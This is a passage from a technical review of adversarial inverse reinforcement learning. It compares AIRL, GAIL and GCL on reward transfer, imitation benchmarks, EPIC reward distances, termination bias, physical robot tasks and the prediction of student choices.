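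This result matches what the recovery theorems predict and probably goes slightly further, because the theorem about g assumes deterministic dynamics, whereas a randomly drawn transition matrix normally lets one action lead to several states. But the test is also close to a best case, because the true reward depends only on the state, and when four actions have unrelated random effects in every state, almost no wrong reward can explain the same behaviour.

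### A moved wall and two disabled legs

The next two tests used continuous control. In the first, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze, going left around a wall during training and right around it in the test environment. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tests, they trained a new policy on the learned reward in the changed environment. GAIL has no reward to reuse, so they ran its old policy unchanged in the new environment. The scores are means of five runs, and higher is better.

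| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, old policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL did almost as well as the true reward. The state-action reward encouraged the point mass to take its old route, which the wall now blocked, so the blocked-door problem also occurs in a trained neural network.

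The ant result is more mixed. State-only AIRL was the only IRL method that got the disabled ant to move forwards. The intact ant ran sideways, but the disabled one had to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that copying the old actions could not have produced. However, its score was only about 41% of what the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward on the same body. The state-only reward closed about 48% of the gap between the scores of the state-action version and the true reward, compared with 98% in the maze.

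Accounts of the experiment tend to omit that AIRL earned less than half of the attainable score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, calls the demonstration dramatic and accurately contrasts GAIL's complete failure with AIRL's new crawling gait, but does not mention the shortfall.

The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because the AIRL policies could train in the new environment and GAIL's could not. A fairer comparison would train a new policy on GAIL's discriminator, held fixed. In *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, new agents trained on such a discriminator reached unseen goals about as often as agents trained on one version of AIRL's reward (62% and 59% of the time), although a state-only g transferred best. The most informative comparison in Fu and colleagues' experiments is therefore between the two versions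 of AIRL, which differ only in whether the reward can depend on the action.

The ant may have fallen short because its true reward includes something that a state-only reward cannot express. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) point out in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards for locomotion normally include a penalty for large actions. Another possible reason is that the learned reward was harder to optimise. The choice of optimiser may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues recommended training the new policy with soft actor-critic instead of PPO after transfer tests that included a disabled ant.

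The form of the learned reward may have helped on this task. In the continuous tasks, Fu and colleagues made g a weighted sum of the state measurements and used a neural network only for the shaping term h. A reward for running forwards fits that form well because it is nearly proportional to one measurement, forward speed. A weighted sum also has less capacity than a network to absorb shaping. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a large network for g would transfer equally well.

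Other researchers have repeated the tests with mixed success. When Qureshi and colleagues ran both tests, state-only AIRL scored −8.07 in the maze and 175.51 on the ant, while the state-action version scored −19.28 and 46.12. State-only AIRL still did better, but the state-action reward did much better than in the original paper, so the size of the difference depends on the details of the set-up. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant of AIRL that reuses old experience. Its learned reward failed to retrain the ant after it lost two legs, but succeeded on a custom ant with a different body. The paper suggests that the particular leg changes in the original experiment may have made relearning easier.

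### Imitation without transfer

Fu and colleagues also compared the algorithms on imitation alone, in the environment where the expert had performed. Each algorithm received 50 demonstrations. The scores are again true rewards averaged over five runs.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
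| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

AIRL with a state-action reward and GAIL score similarly on every task. Each is ahead on two, and since Fu and colleagues report no spread between runs, the differences could be due to chance. They note that the similar scores contradict a common belief that learning a reward first is a less efficient way to imitate. They also say that such tests amount in a sense to testing on the training set, and that the scores leave little room for improvement. The table is good evidence that AIRL can imitate these experts, but it is not evidence about whether the learned rewards are right.

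GAN-GCL failed on every task except Pendulum, the simplest. On Swimmer it did hardly better than a random policy, and on Half-Cheetah it closed 11% of the gap between random and expert performance. These results support classifying single steps instead of whole trajectories. They aren't evidence against guided cost learning as Finn and colleagues built it in 2016, because GAN-GCL lacks that algorithm's fitted linear dynamics, hand-chosen torque penalty and regularisers.

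### The price of a reward that transfers

In the imitation experiments, restricting the reward to the state reduced AIRL's score on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, from 1839.8 to 891.9. The loss was smaller on the ant, at about 12%, and negligible on Swimmer.

A penalty on effort would explain such a loss. Suppose that two motor settings take the robot from the same state to the same next state, but one has an effort penalty of 0.2 and the other 0.6. Under the maximum entropy model, the expert picks the setting with the smaller penalty e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as often. The state-only version can't represent that preference, because f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) is identical for the two settings. The discriminator then gives the policy no reason to save effort, and the true reward penalizes any effort it wastes. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the small loss on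 Swimmer shows that the restriction does not always do much harm.

Together, the two tables show that the state-action version of AIRL imitates as well as GAIL but learns a reward that fails when the environment changes, while the state-only version learns a reward that transfers but can imitate much less well. Summaries of the paper that say AIRL matches GAIL and also transfers combine results from the two versions. A user has to choose one before training, based on whether effort or a future change in the environment matters more.

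Qureshi and colleagues tried to avoid the choice. Their method keeps a reward that depends on both state and action, but replaces the freely learned h with *empowerment*, a measure of how much the agent's actions can influence the next state. They also use empowerment to regularise the policy, to keep it from overfitting the demonstrations. They report that the resulting rewards transfer better than AIRL's. This doesn't contradict the theorem that only state-only rewards are safe under all dynamics, because they tested transfer in only two changed environments.

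### Half a million agents

The first large comparisons by other groups date from 2021. They compared only imitation, and they are easy to misread because "AIRL" can mean either the complete algorithm or just its formula for the policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D).

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents at Google. Their program had over 50 settings, including the reward formula, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the size of each network. They chose these at random and looked at which values were common among the best agents. They also reported the 95th percentile of performance for each value, roughly what a user could expect from the best of 13 random attempts. Eight of the ten tasks used demonstrations from trained programs, and involved robots that run and a robot hand that turns a pen, opens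 a door or hammers a nail. The other two used human demonstrations of the door and hammer tasks.

Most of this study tested the AIRL formula, log D − log(1 − D), with an ordinary classifier. In that case, the formula gives the classifier's raw output before conversion to a probability. This output contains no separate f or g, so it leaves nothing to reuse after training. The AIRL formula gave the best results with demonstrations from programs, but −log(1 − D) did better with human demonstrations.

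Orsini and colleagues think the reason is the divergence that each formula minimises. With a perfect discriminator, the AIRL formula corresponds to the reverse KL divergence, which is infinite if the policy ever visits a state that the expert never visits. The alternative corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. This limit matters when the policy cannot match the expert exactly, as was the case here. The human demonstrators could stop whenever they considered the task done, but every attempt by the robot hand lasted exactly 200 steps. The demonstrators also paused to think, so in some states their most frequent action was to do nothing and the useful action was rare.

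These human tasks also depart from the usual design, in which a programmed expert pursues the simulator's "true" reward. In the door task, that reward is highest when the door is fully open, but the demonstrators sometimes stopped a little earlier, so they were not pursuing exactly the same goal. Orsini and colleagues still consider the reward a reasonable measure of quality, and conclude that demonstrations from programs are a poor proxy for human ones. Because they had only two human tasks, they are cautious about which formula is better in general.

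The study also tested the two parts of AIRL's discriminator as optional additions. The shaping term made little difference. Including log π(a|s) in the discriminator significantly reduced performance, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic. Orsini and colleagues add that AIRL includes these parts to recover transferable rewards, not to speed up imitation, and they did not test transfer. For imitation, the choice between formulas often mattered less than rescaling the state measurements to a common range, a routine step that greatly helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

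### A comparison with the full discriminator

Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, did run the full AIRL method, with a discriminator that includes g(s,a), h and the policy's own probabilities. They also gave GAIL the AIRL reward formula, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the discriminator's form. They tested four robots in the PyBullet physics simulator, with five runs per method and equal tuning budgets.

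| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 629 | 509 | 1006 | 220 |
| GAIL with AIRL's formula | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL, full discriminator | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1193 | 645 |
| PPO on the true reward | 936 | 1299 | 1114 | 536 |
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1078 | 1107 |

AIRL beat GAIL on three of the four tasks, but both varied widely between runs, with standard deviations on HalfCheetah of 511 for AIRL and 638 for GAIL. The best method overall was generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), which has no discriminator. It rewards the policy for steps that resemble the expert's and, optionally, penalises it for steps that resemble its own other steps. Its drawback is that it needs far more memory, about 14.5 gigabytes on Hopper compared with 0.6 for AIRL. Behavioural cloning beat AIRL on every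 task except Walker2D. Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend trying methods without adversarial training first.

These scores are far below the near-perfect imitation in the original paper, but the setups differed. In these experiments, the demonstrations came from a partly trained agent, and the learners used PPO, which failed to match the demonstrations on Walker2D even with the true reward. A low score may therefore be due to the optimiser rather than the learned reward.

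Both 2021 studies also used the true reward, which was hidden from the learner, to judge which settings worked best. Arulkumaran and Lillrank chose each method's settings by its true score, and Orsini and colleagues ranked their agents the same way. Someone who needs IRL because no reward is available could not tune it like this, so they would probably get worse results than these benchmarks report.

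### Recent benchmarks

In papers from 2025 and 2026, AIRL mostly appears as a baseline for a newer method, and its results vary widely. The lowest are in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), where every method had a single demonstration and a million steps of practice on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. On a scale where the experts averaged about 106, AIRL averaged 2.8, GAIL 1.9, behavioural cloning 4.6 and the new method 99. The new method first learns from random movements how easily the agent can get from one state to another, then uses this to compare states.

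Fu and colleagues used 50 demonstrations, so a worse result with one is unsurprising. But the number of demonstrations can't be the only cause, because several other adversarial methods averaged more than 80 under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues report results for "AIRL" without distinguishing between the state-only and state-action versions, and they measure only imitation.

In *TW-CRL* (2025), by contrast, AIRL scored about 50% higher than GAIL with five demonstrations of a simple maze. It was the best of the six existing methods, though the paper's own method beat it by 31%. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2025) uses only the state-action version of AIRL as its baseline, because the split into g and h requires the actual next state, which is not always available. That baseline can't show whether AIRL's main idea for transfer works.

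*RILe* (Albaba, Christen and colleagues, 2024) describes AIRL's full discriminator with a state-action reward. AIRL scored slightly below GAIL on each of four standard MuJoCo robots, for example 5,623 against 5,709 on the humanoid. It also scored below GAIL on each of seven harder tasks based on motion capture, often by a wide margin. When a simulated Atlas robot learned to walk, AIRL scored 301 and GAIL 793, compared with 1,000 for the expert. However, AIRL's discriminator needs the policy's probability for each of the expert's actions, and motion capture records positions, not motor commands. The version of AIRL in those seven tests must therefore have differed from the original in some way.

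All four papers propose a rival method, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, so the rankings are weak evidence of how well AIRL could do. They do show that its good 2017 imitation scores are not easy to reproduce in a new set-up.

Albaba and colleagues also tested a learned reward by itself. They froze AIRL's reward for the humanoid and trained new agents on it with random noise added to their actions. The score fell from 5,623 without noise to 5,005 with mild noise and 4,967 with strong noise, which is about 12% below the score without noise. The reward could therefore train a new agent after a small change in the dynamics. But the noise leaves the humanoid's body and the best way to run largely unchanged, so this is an easier test than disabling two of an ant's legs. Without the score of an agent trained on the true reward under the same noise,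 we also can't tell how much of the loss comes from the learned reward rather than the noise.

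## Direct tests of learned rewards and of the code

A policy's performance is an unreliable test of the learned reward it was trained on. The policy may do well even though the reward has a flaw that only matters once conditions change, or do badly because the reinforcement learning algorithm failed to optimise a correct reward. To avoid both problems, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing the learned reward with the true one directly, without training a policy.

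### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step removes any shaping from each reward R by computing

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where S, A and S' are states and actions drawn at random. If R contains a potential Φ, the added terms contain the same potential with the opposite sign, so it cancels. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into a distance:

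distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Two rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor have distance 0. Uncorrelated rewards have distance 0.71, and exactly opposed ones have distance 1.

For example, suppose the plate is either in the slot or away from it, and there is no discounting. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends in the slot. A shaped version adds a potential of 2 for the slot. A third reward is 1 for every move between the two places.

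| Step | True | Shaped | Moving | True, adjusted | Shaped, adjusted | Moving, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away to away | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Away to slot | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slot to away | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slot to slot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For the shaped reward, the average step earns −0.5 from the slot, 1.5 from away, and 0.5 overall. The adjusted value for "away to slot" is therefore 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. After adjustment, the true and shaped rewards are identical, so the distance between them is 0. The reward for moving is at a distance of 0.71 from both. A demonstration that stops once the plate is in the slot fits all three rewards, but a robot trained on the reward for moving would keep taking the plate out and putting it back.

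Gleave and colleagues proved that a policy optimal for a reward close to the true one can't lose much return, even under new dynamics. In a finite environment, the loss is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the distance between the two rewards. Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is at least 1 and is larger when the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of ±1, no policy can lose more than 200, so even with K = 1 the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.125.

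The guarantee also holds in only one direction, since a reward far from the true one may still produce good behaviour. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later measure called DARD accounts for the environment's dynamics, and a family called STARC gives both lower and upper bounds on the loss.

### A good policy with a bad reward

Gleave and colleagues used EPIC to evaluate learned rewards in the maze with a moved wall, where Fu and colleagues had found that a state-only AIRL reward trained new policies almost as well as the true reward. They compared AIRL with regression, which fits a network to the true reward's values, and preference learning, which fits one to judgements of which of two short trajectories is better. The distances below use a mixture of random and expert behaviour as the coverage distribution, and the scores of new policies are averages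 over nine runs.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, training maze | New policy, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.03 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.06 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL runs produced a policy about as good as one trained on the true reward, but the rewards they learned failed to train a new policy, even in the maze where AIRL had learned them. The state-only restriction is meant to protect against changes in the dynamics, but the dynamics in that maze had not changed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable for the steps that AIRL's own policy takes but wrong for the steps that a new policy takes early in training.

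The comparison with the other two methods is uneven, because regression uses the true reward and preference learning uses judgements derived from it, while AIRL uses only demonstrations. The new policies were also trained with PPO, and Zhang and colleagues later found that soft actor-critic performed much better with AIRL's rewards. But PPO worked well with the true reward in this maze, and the EPIC distance, which involves no policy training, was also large. EPIC ignores shaping, so that distance is the same for f as for g, and the leftover shaping term can't explain it.

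EPIC can also miss a flaw in a reward if its coverage leaves out the states where the flaw lies. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except for a larger bonus at a spot far from the goal. Under expert coverage, its distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 because experts never go near that spot, yet new policies trained on it scored about −30. The distance was large only under mixed coverage, at 0.40. By contrast, the order of the four learned rewards was the same under random, expert and mixed coverage.

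A more recent result gives reason not to rank rewards by EPIC alone. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured the EPIC distance between a benchmark's reference reward and the rewards that several design methods produced over repeated rounds. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on ten robot manipulation tasks and +0.08 on MuJoCo tasks. The coverage distribution came only from competent policies, so it was narrower than Gleave and colleagues recommend. Still, a large distance alone is weak evidence against a reward. The evidence against AIRL's rewards in the maze is stronger because new policies trained on them also failed.

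### Starting again with a new policy

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains why a reward can fail in the environment where it was learned. Older IRL methods trained a policy to completion on every candidate reward, so they had already tested the final reward as a later user would use it. GAIL and AIRL save time by improving one policy a little in each round. Their final reward is used only on a policy that is already nearly as good as the expert, so training doesn't test whether that reward can guide an untrained policy.

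Their experiments used GAIL with a discriminator that saw only states, and 100 expert trajectories per task. New policies trained on the final reward, in the same environment, ended with a negative score on the ant and stalled below the expert on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. Three changes helped considerably:

- The discriminator trained on trajectories from every earlier policy, not only the latest.
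- The reward was the average of five discriminators, each trained against its own policy.
- The program occasionally restarted the policy from scratch, which forced the discriminator to deal with beginners again.

Sapora and colleagues then used an evolutionary search to find a shaping term that made the reward faster to learn from. New policies trained with this term matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid.

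This is indirect evidence about AIRL. GAIL's score should become flat when training succeeds, so its failure is less surprising than a failure of AIRL's g would be. But AIRL trains in the same gradual way, and the remedies resemble one that Fu and colleagues already used, which was to keep samples from the previous 20 rounds. The problem also extends to rewards learned from human feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by McKinney and colleagues that such rewards, when learned during a policy's training, can fail to train a new policy from scratch. The 2025 paper's repaired rewards trained new policies to near-optimal performance in three simulators, but in one of them, a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during reward learning.

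*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the theorem that AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant, but adds that the theorem does not apply if the alternating updates never converge or settle at the wrong solution, either of which may happen. Silue and colleagues found that AIRL struggled to learn an informative reward for a two-player form of poker. They add a penalty on the squared difference between f and the true reward on the expert's steps, which requires already knowing the reward that IRL is meant to find. The penalty also pulls f towards the reward, while AIRL's own loss pulls it towards the expert's advantage, which is generally a different function.

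### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Some apparent successes have little to do with the demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced them to the sign of the reward, using an environment with three states. From state 1 the agent can go to state 2. From state 2 it can go back to state 1 or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes straight from state 1 to state 2 to the goal, and the learner returns to state 1 once before finishing.

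Half of the expert's steps are "1 to 2" and half are "2 to goal". Half of the learner's steps are "1 to 2", a quarter are "2 to goal", and a quarter are the step back, "2 to 1". These frequencies determine the best discriminator D, which here is the probability that a step is the expert's. D then determines the reward under each common formula.

| Step | D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
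|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 2 to goal | 2/3 | 1.10 | −0.41 | 0.69 |

The first formula is never negative. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, but the detour earns 2.44 because the learner collects the reward for "1 to 2" twice. The policy therefore gets a higher return by stepping back, even though the discriminator correctly classifies that step as a mistake.

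The second formula is never positive, which causes the opposite problem in tasks where the agent has to survive. If a hopping robot receives a negative reward at every step and the episode ends when it falls, it can limit its loss by falling at once. Both problems arise because the program counts everything after the end of an episode as zero, which is the worst possible outcome if all other rewards are positive and the best if they are all negative.

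When the bias suits the task, it can look like learning. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the first formula gave a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever the robot did. The policy used no demonstrations but scored about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning. On simulated arm tasks that require speed, a trained version of the same always-positive reward failed completely with 600 demonstrations.

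AIRL's formula, in the last column, can take either sign and ranks the steps correctly here. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that such rewards are unbiased and can overcome both problems. Kostrikov and colleagues disagree, because the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy steps early in training. If D is 0.1, the reward is −2.2 per step, and the agent may learn to end the episode before it learns anything else. Both can be right, because a formula that can take either sign can still give negative rewards early in training. The bias can also return after training, because the constant that AIRL's theorem leaves undetermined in g may be positive or negative.

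The fix is to learn a reward for having finished the episode. The program adds an artificial state after the end of each episode, marked by an extra input, and the discriminator learns from the demonstrations whether experts tend to reach it. The agent then receives that state's reward at every step forever. If the reward is 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99, finishing adds 9.9 to the discounted return.

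Orsini and colleagues found that, without the fix, the always-positive formula did much better than the others on tasks where better behaviour makes episodes longer, and that the fix removed this advantage.

Another way to avoid the problem is to give every episode the same length. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) tested AIRL this way in their paper on the Python library *imitation*, with five runs per task.

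| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −356 | −272 | −60 | 1 | −22 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1953 | 3446 | 2243 | 283 | 2512 |
| GAIL | 2126 | 3010 | 2671 | 294 | 2643 |
| AIRL | −110 | 3444 | 2675 | 276 | 722 |
| Expert | 2408 | 3465 | 2631 | 298 | 2673 |

AIRL was close to the expert on three tasks but closed only 9% of the gap between random and expert performance on the ant and 28% on Walker. In this library GAIL and AIRL share most of their training code and differ in the discriminator, so a general bug is unlikely to explain the poor results on those two tasks. According to the paper, Fu and colleagues used a custom ant and never tested Walker.

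### Small tasks that isolate one fault

A poor score on a simulated ant could have many causes, so Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, designed small tasks that each test a single ability or a single known flaw. They ran every algorithm 15 times per task for 500,000 steps, with mostly default settings and no tuning. The scores measure policies, so they test the algorithms and their code more than the learned rewards.

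Two of the tasks check for termination bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or leave early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the +1 task and did worse than random on the −1 task, while a third did the reverse. Anyone who had tested only one implementation on one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about GAIL.

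AIRL's implementations also performed differently. In the Parabola task, a point moves steadily to the right and the agent adjusts its height to follow a randomly chosen curve for 20 steps. AIRL from the imitation library came close to the expert, while AIRL from the code that Justin Fu released did worse than random. But on a task of walking to a nearby goal on a large grid, Fu's code beat the library's state-action version. Freire and colleagues do not identify which lines of code caused these differences. Their result means that a published AIRL score depends partly on the implementation used.

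LargestSum tests whether an algorithm can handle many inputs. The agent sees 50 random numbers and must say whether the first 25 or the last 25 have the larger sum, and then the episode ends. Behavioural cloning matched the expert, while most of the other methods, including AIRL, fell short. Cloning's main weakness is that its errors compound over an episode, but here each episode has only one decision, so the task is ordinary classification. State-only AIRL did poorly because the reward depends on the agent's answer, which a state-only reward cannot represent.

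In InitShift, the learner starts somewhere the expert never went. The expert starts at the first fork of a small tree and turns right twice to reach a reward of 2. The learner starts on the left branch, where turning left earns 1 and turning right earns −1. Methods with a state-action reward did worse than random because the expert always turned right, and they learned to reward that action itself. State-only AIRL did not learn to reward turning right, but it scored close to random because the demonstrations contained no information about the two states it could reach. Preference learning solved the task easily, since it could compare outcomes on the left branch. The failure lies in the data, because no method could work out the correct turn from these demonstrations alone.

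### Chance and the maximum entropy formula

AIRL does better on RiskyPath, a test based on the earlier example of a risky shortcut. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the goal and −100 for each step it spends in the bad state.

The lucky shortcut arrives one step sooner than the safe route, so its total reward is higher by 1. The original maximum entropy model therefore makes it about 2.7 times as likely as the safe route, as though the agent could choose to be lucky. In the tests, the original method did poorly, as expected, and the causal version did well.

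AIRL avoids the fault because its discriminator evaluates one state and action at a time. It compares how often the expert and the learner choose the shortcut. Since the expert never does, a lucky outcome doesn't raise the reward for choosing it. GAN-GCL scores whole trajectories, so it is still vulnerable to the fault. The test covers only AIRL's behaviour, and the theorem that g equals the true reward still fails when the environment involves chance.

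### Are the default settings to blame?

These tests may understate how well AIRL performs when tuned. In the maze, Gleave and colleagues used near-default settings for AIRL but searched for good ones for regression and preference learning, because they were testing the distance measure, not ranking the algorithms. They did keep the best of five AIRL runs, which favoured AIRL. Freire and colleagues tuned nothing. Settings matter a great deal in this family of methods, and good ones can be hard to guess. Orsini and colleagues found that, with some ways of regularising the discriminator, its best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

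Tuning is not always enough to make AIRL perform well. It mostly did worse than behavioural cloning in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison, even though the methods were tuned equally. But they left out the fix for terminal states, so better handling of episode endings might have changed the result.

The objection is also much stronger for policies than for rewards. Orsini and colleagues, like Arulkumaran and Lillrank, looked for settings that produce a good policy. In the maze, the state-action version of AIRL had the better policy of the two (−5.05 against −5.43) but the worse reward (a distance of 0.89 against 0.40), so someone choosing between them by the usual score would have picked the one with the worse reward. Better settings may well produce better rewards, but a search for them would have to score each candidate by training a new policy on its reward, which multiplies the computation,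 and someone would still have to judge the new policy's behaviour without knowing the true reward.

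## Evidence from physical robots and human data

Finn and colleagues tested GCL on a real robot, and later studies have applied AIRL to recordings of people. Researchers can judge a physical robot by its results, such as unbroken plates or almonds in a cup, even if nobody can write down the true reward. Recordings of people who drive, walk or study are harder to use as a test, because researchers can often check only whether the learner acts as those people did.

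### GCL in simulation

Before using a robot, Finn and colleagues tested GCL on three simulated tasks, with 20 to 32 demonstrations each. A point had to travel around obstacles, an arm with three links had to reach past obstacles to a goal, and an arm with seven joints had to push a peg into a hole 10 cm deep. The expert was a program that minimised a known cost. For the peg, that cost had the form

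w·d² + v·log(d² + α),

where d is the distance of the peg from its target in the hole, and w, v and α are constants. The logarithm is there for precision. With w and v set to 1 and α to 0.0001, for example, closing the last 10 cm lowers the first term by only 0.01 but the second by about 4.6.

Finn and colleagues compared GCL with relative entropy IRL and the path integral method of Kalakrishnan and colleagues. They gave both older methods a neural network cost function too, and averaged the results over four test conditions. GCL generally learned harder tasks than the older methods, which generally did not improve with more samples. The sample counts even favoured the older methods, because they left out the further trials those methods needed to train a controller on the finished cost function.

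These results concern only motion. Finn and colleagues knew the true cost but did not report how closely the learned cost matched it. GCL's controller was also trained together with the cost, in the same condition used for testing.

### The plate and the almonds

On the PR2 robot, Finn and colleagues compared GCL with relative entropy IRL, the better of the two older methods in simulation. The paper's main text reports 25 to 30 hand-guided demonstrations per task, but the appendix lists 20 for the plate task and 30 for the almond task. Both algorithms started with a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration.

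The plate demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43 cm rack, and the robot learned at a tenth position between them. A trial succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot. Breakage was a real risk, since the robot had already cracked a plate while using a hand-written cost function.

In the other task, the robot had to carry a cup of almonds upright to a second cup and pour the almonds into it. The second cup's position varied between demonstrations within an area of 28 by 13 cm. The robot had to locate it from a few visual features, which a separate network had learned from 3,000 camera images. The score was the share of 15 almonds that landed in the second cup, averaged over two cup positions. A score of 84.7% means that about 13 of the 15 almonds went in on average.

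| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | GCL, controller learned with the cost | GCL, new controller trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, affine | 0% | 0% | not reported |

GCL used 90 trials for the plate task, 75 for one cup position and 130 for the other. At five seconds per trial, the plate task took less than eight minutes of robot motion. Relative entropy IRL used slightly more trials than GCL for the plate task and 150 for each cup position, so a shortage of samples does not explain its failure.

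The affine cost uses the raw state measurements instead of learned features, which makes it a quadratic. A quadratic can make the preferred tilt of the cup change gradually with its position, but it can't keep the cup upright all the way and then suddenly favour tipping it. That is probably why the affine cost failed completely.

### Why the controller did better than the cost

When Finn and colleagues trained a new controller on the finished pouring cost, the share of almonds in the cup fell from 84.7% to 34%, or from about 13 almonds to 5. They attribute the drop to a cost that explains the demonstrations only locally. They add that none of the earlier sample-based methods in their comparison learned a good global cost for these tasks either.

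The contrast with the plate task supports the explanation that the cost was local, even though the finished plate cost successfully trained new controllers for other slots. The plate network received the gripper's position *relative to the slot*, so choosing another slot left the problem almost unchanged. The pouring network had to infer the cup's position from visual features, so a new position gave it unfamiliar input.

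However, the experiment does not prove that explanation, because the training of the new controller may have been at fault. Nobody can check this directly, because the true cost function of a person pouring almonds is unknown. The test also covered only two cup positions, and the paper does not report the number of test pours or how much their results varied.

Someone who only wants the almonds poured can keep the controller and discard the learned cost function. But each new cup position then requires another run of GCL, with roughly a hundred new trials, which a reusable cost function was supposed to avoid.

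Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a cost directly from image pixels. This failed, and they concluded that the problem was too underdetermined without better regularisation for images. One difficulty they mention is that demonstration images look very different from images of the robot's own trials, particularly when a person is guiding the arm. A flexible network could then assign a low cost to any image with a person in it, regardless of the almonds.

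### Predicting how students choose to study

In *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2024) used AIRL as one of several baselines for predicting students' decisions. Their data came from 128 undergraduates who worked through twelve probability problems in a tutoring program. The students could solve the next problem alone, watch the program solve it, or work on it with the program. The program recorded 142 measurements of each student's situation, such as the average time per step and the number of hints requested.

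Because these methods assume good demonstrators, Islam and colleagues kept only 53 of the students. They grouped scores from before and after training as low, medium or high, and selected students who had moved up a group or stayed in the high group.

There was no true reward to check against, so the study measured how often each method chose the same action as the student in data it had not seen. One test used five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest. The other used data from 24 students in spring 2021 for training and tested predictions of the choices made by 29 students in spring 2022.

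| Method | Accuracy, cross-validation | Accuracy, following year |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| GAIL | 0.387 | 0.393 |
| AIRL | 0.365 | 0.341 |
| EDM | 0.737 | 0.669 |
| EM-EDM | 0.795 | 0.745 |

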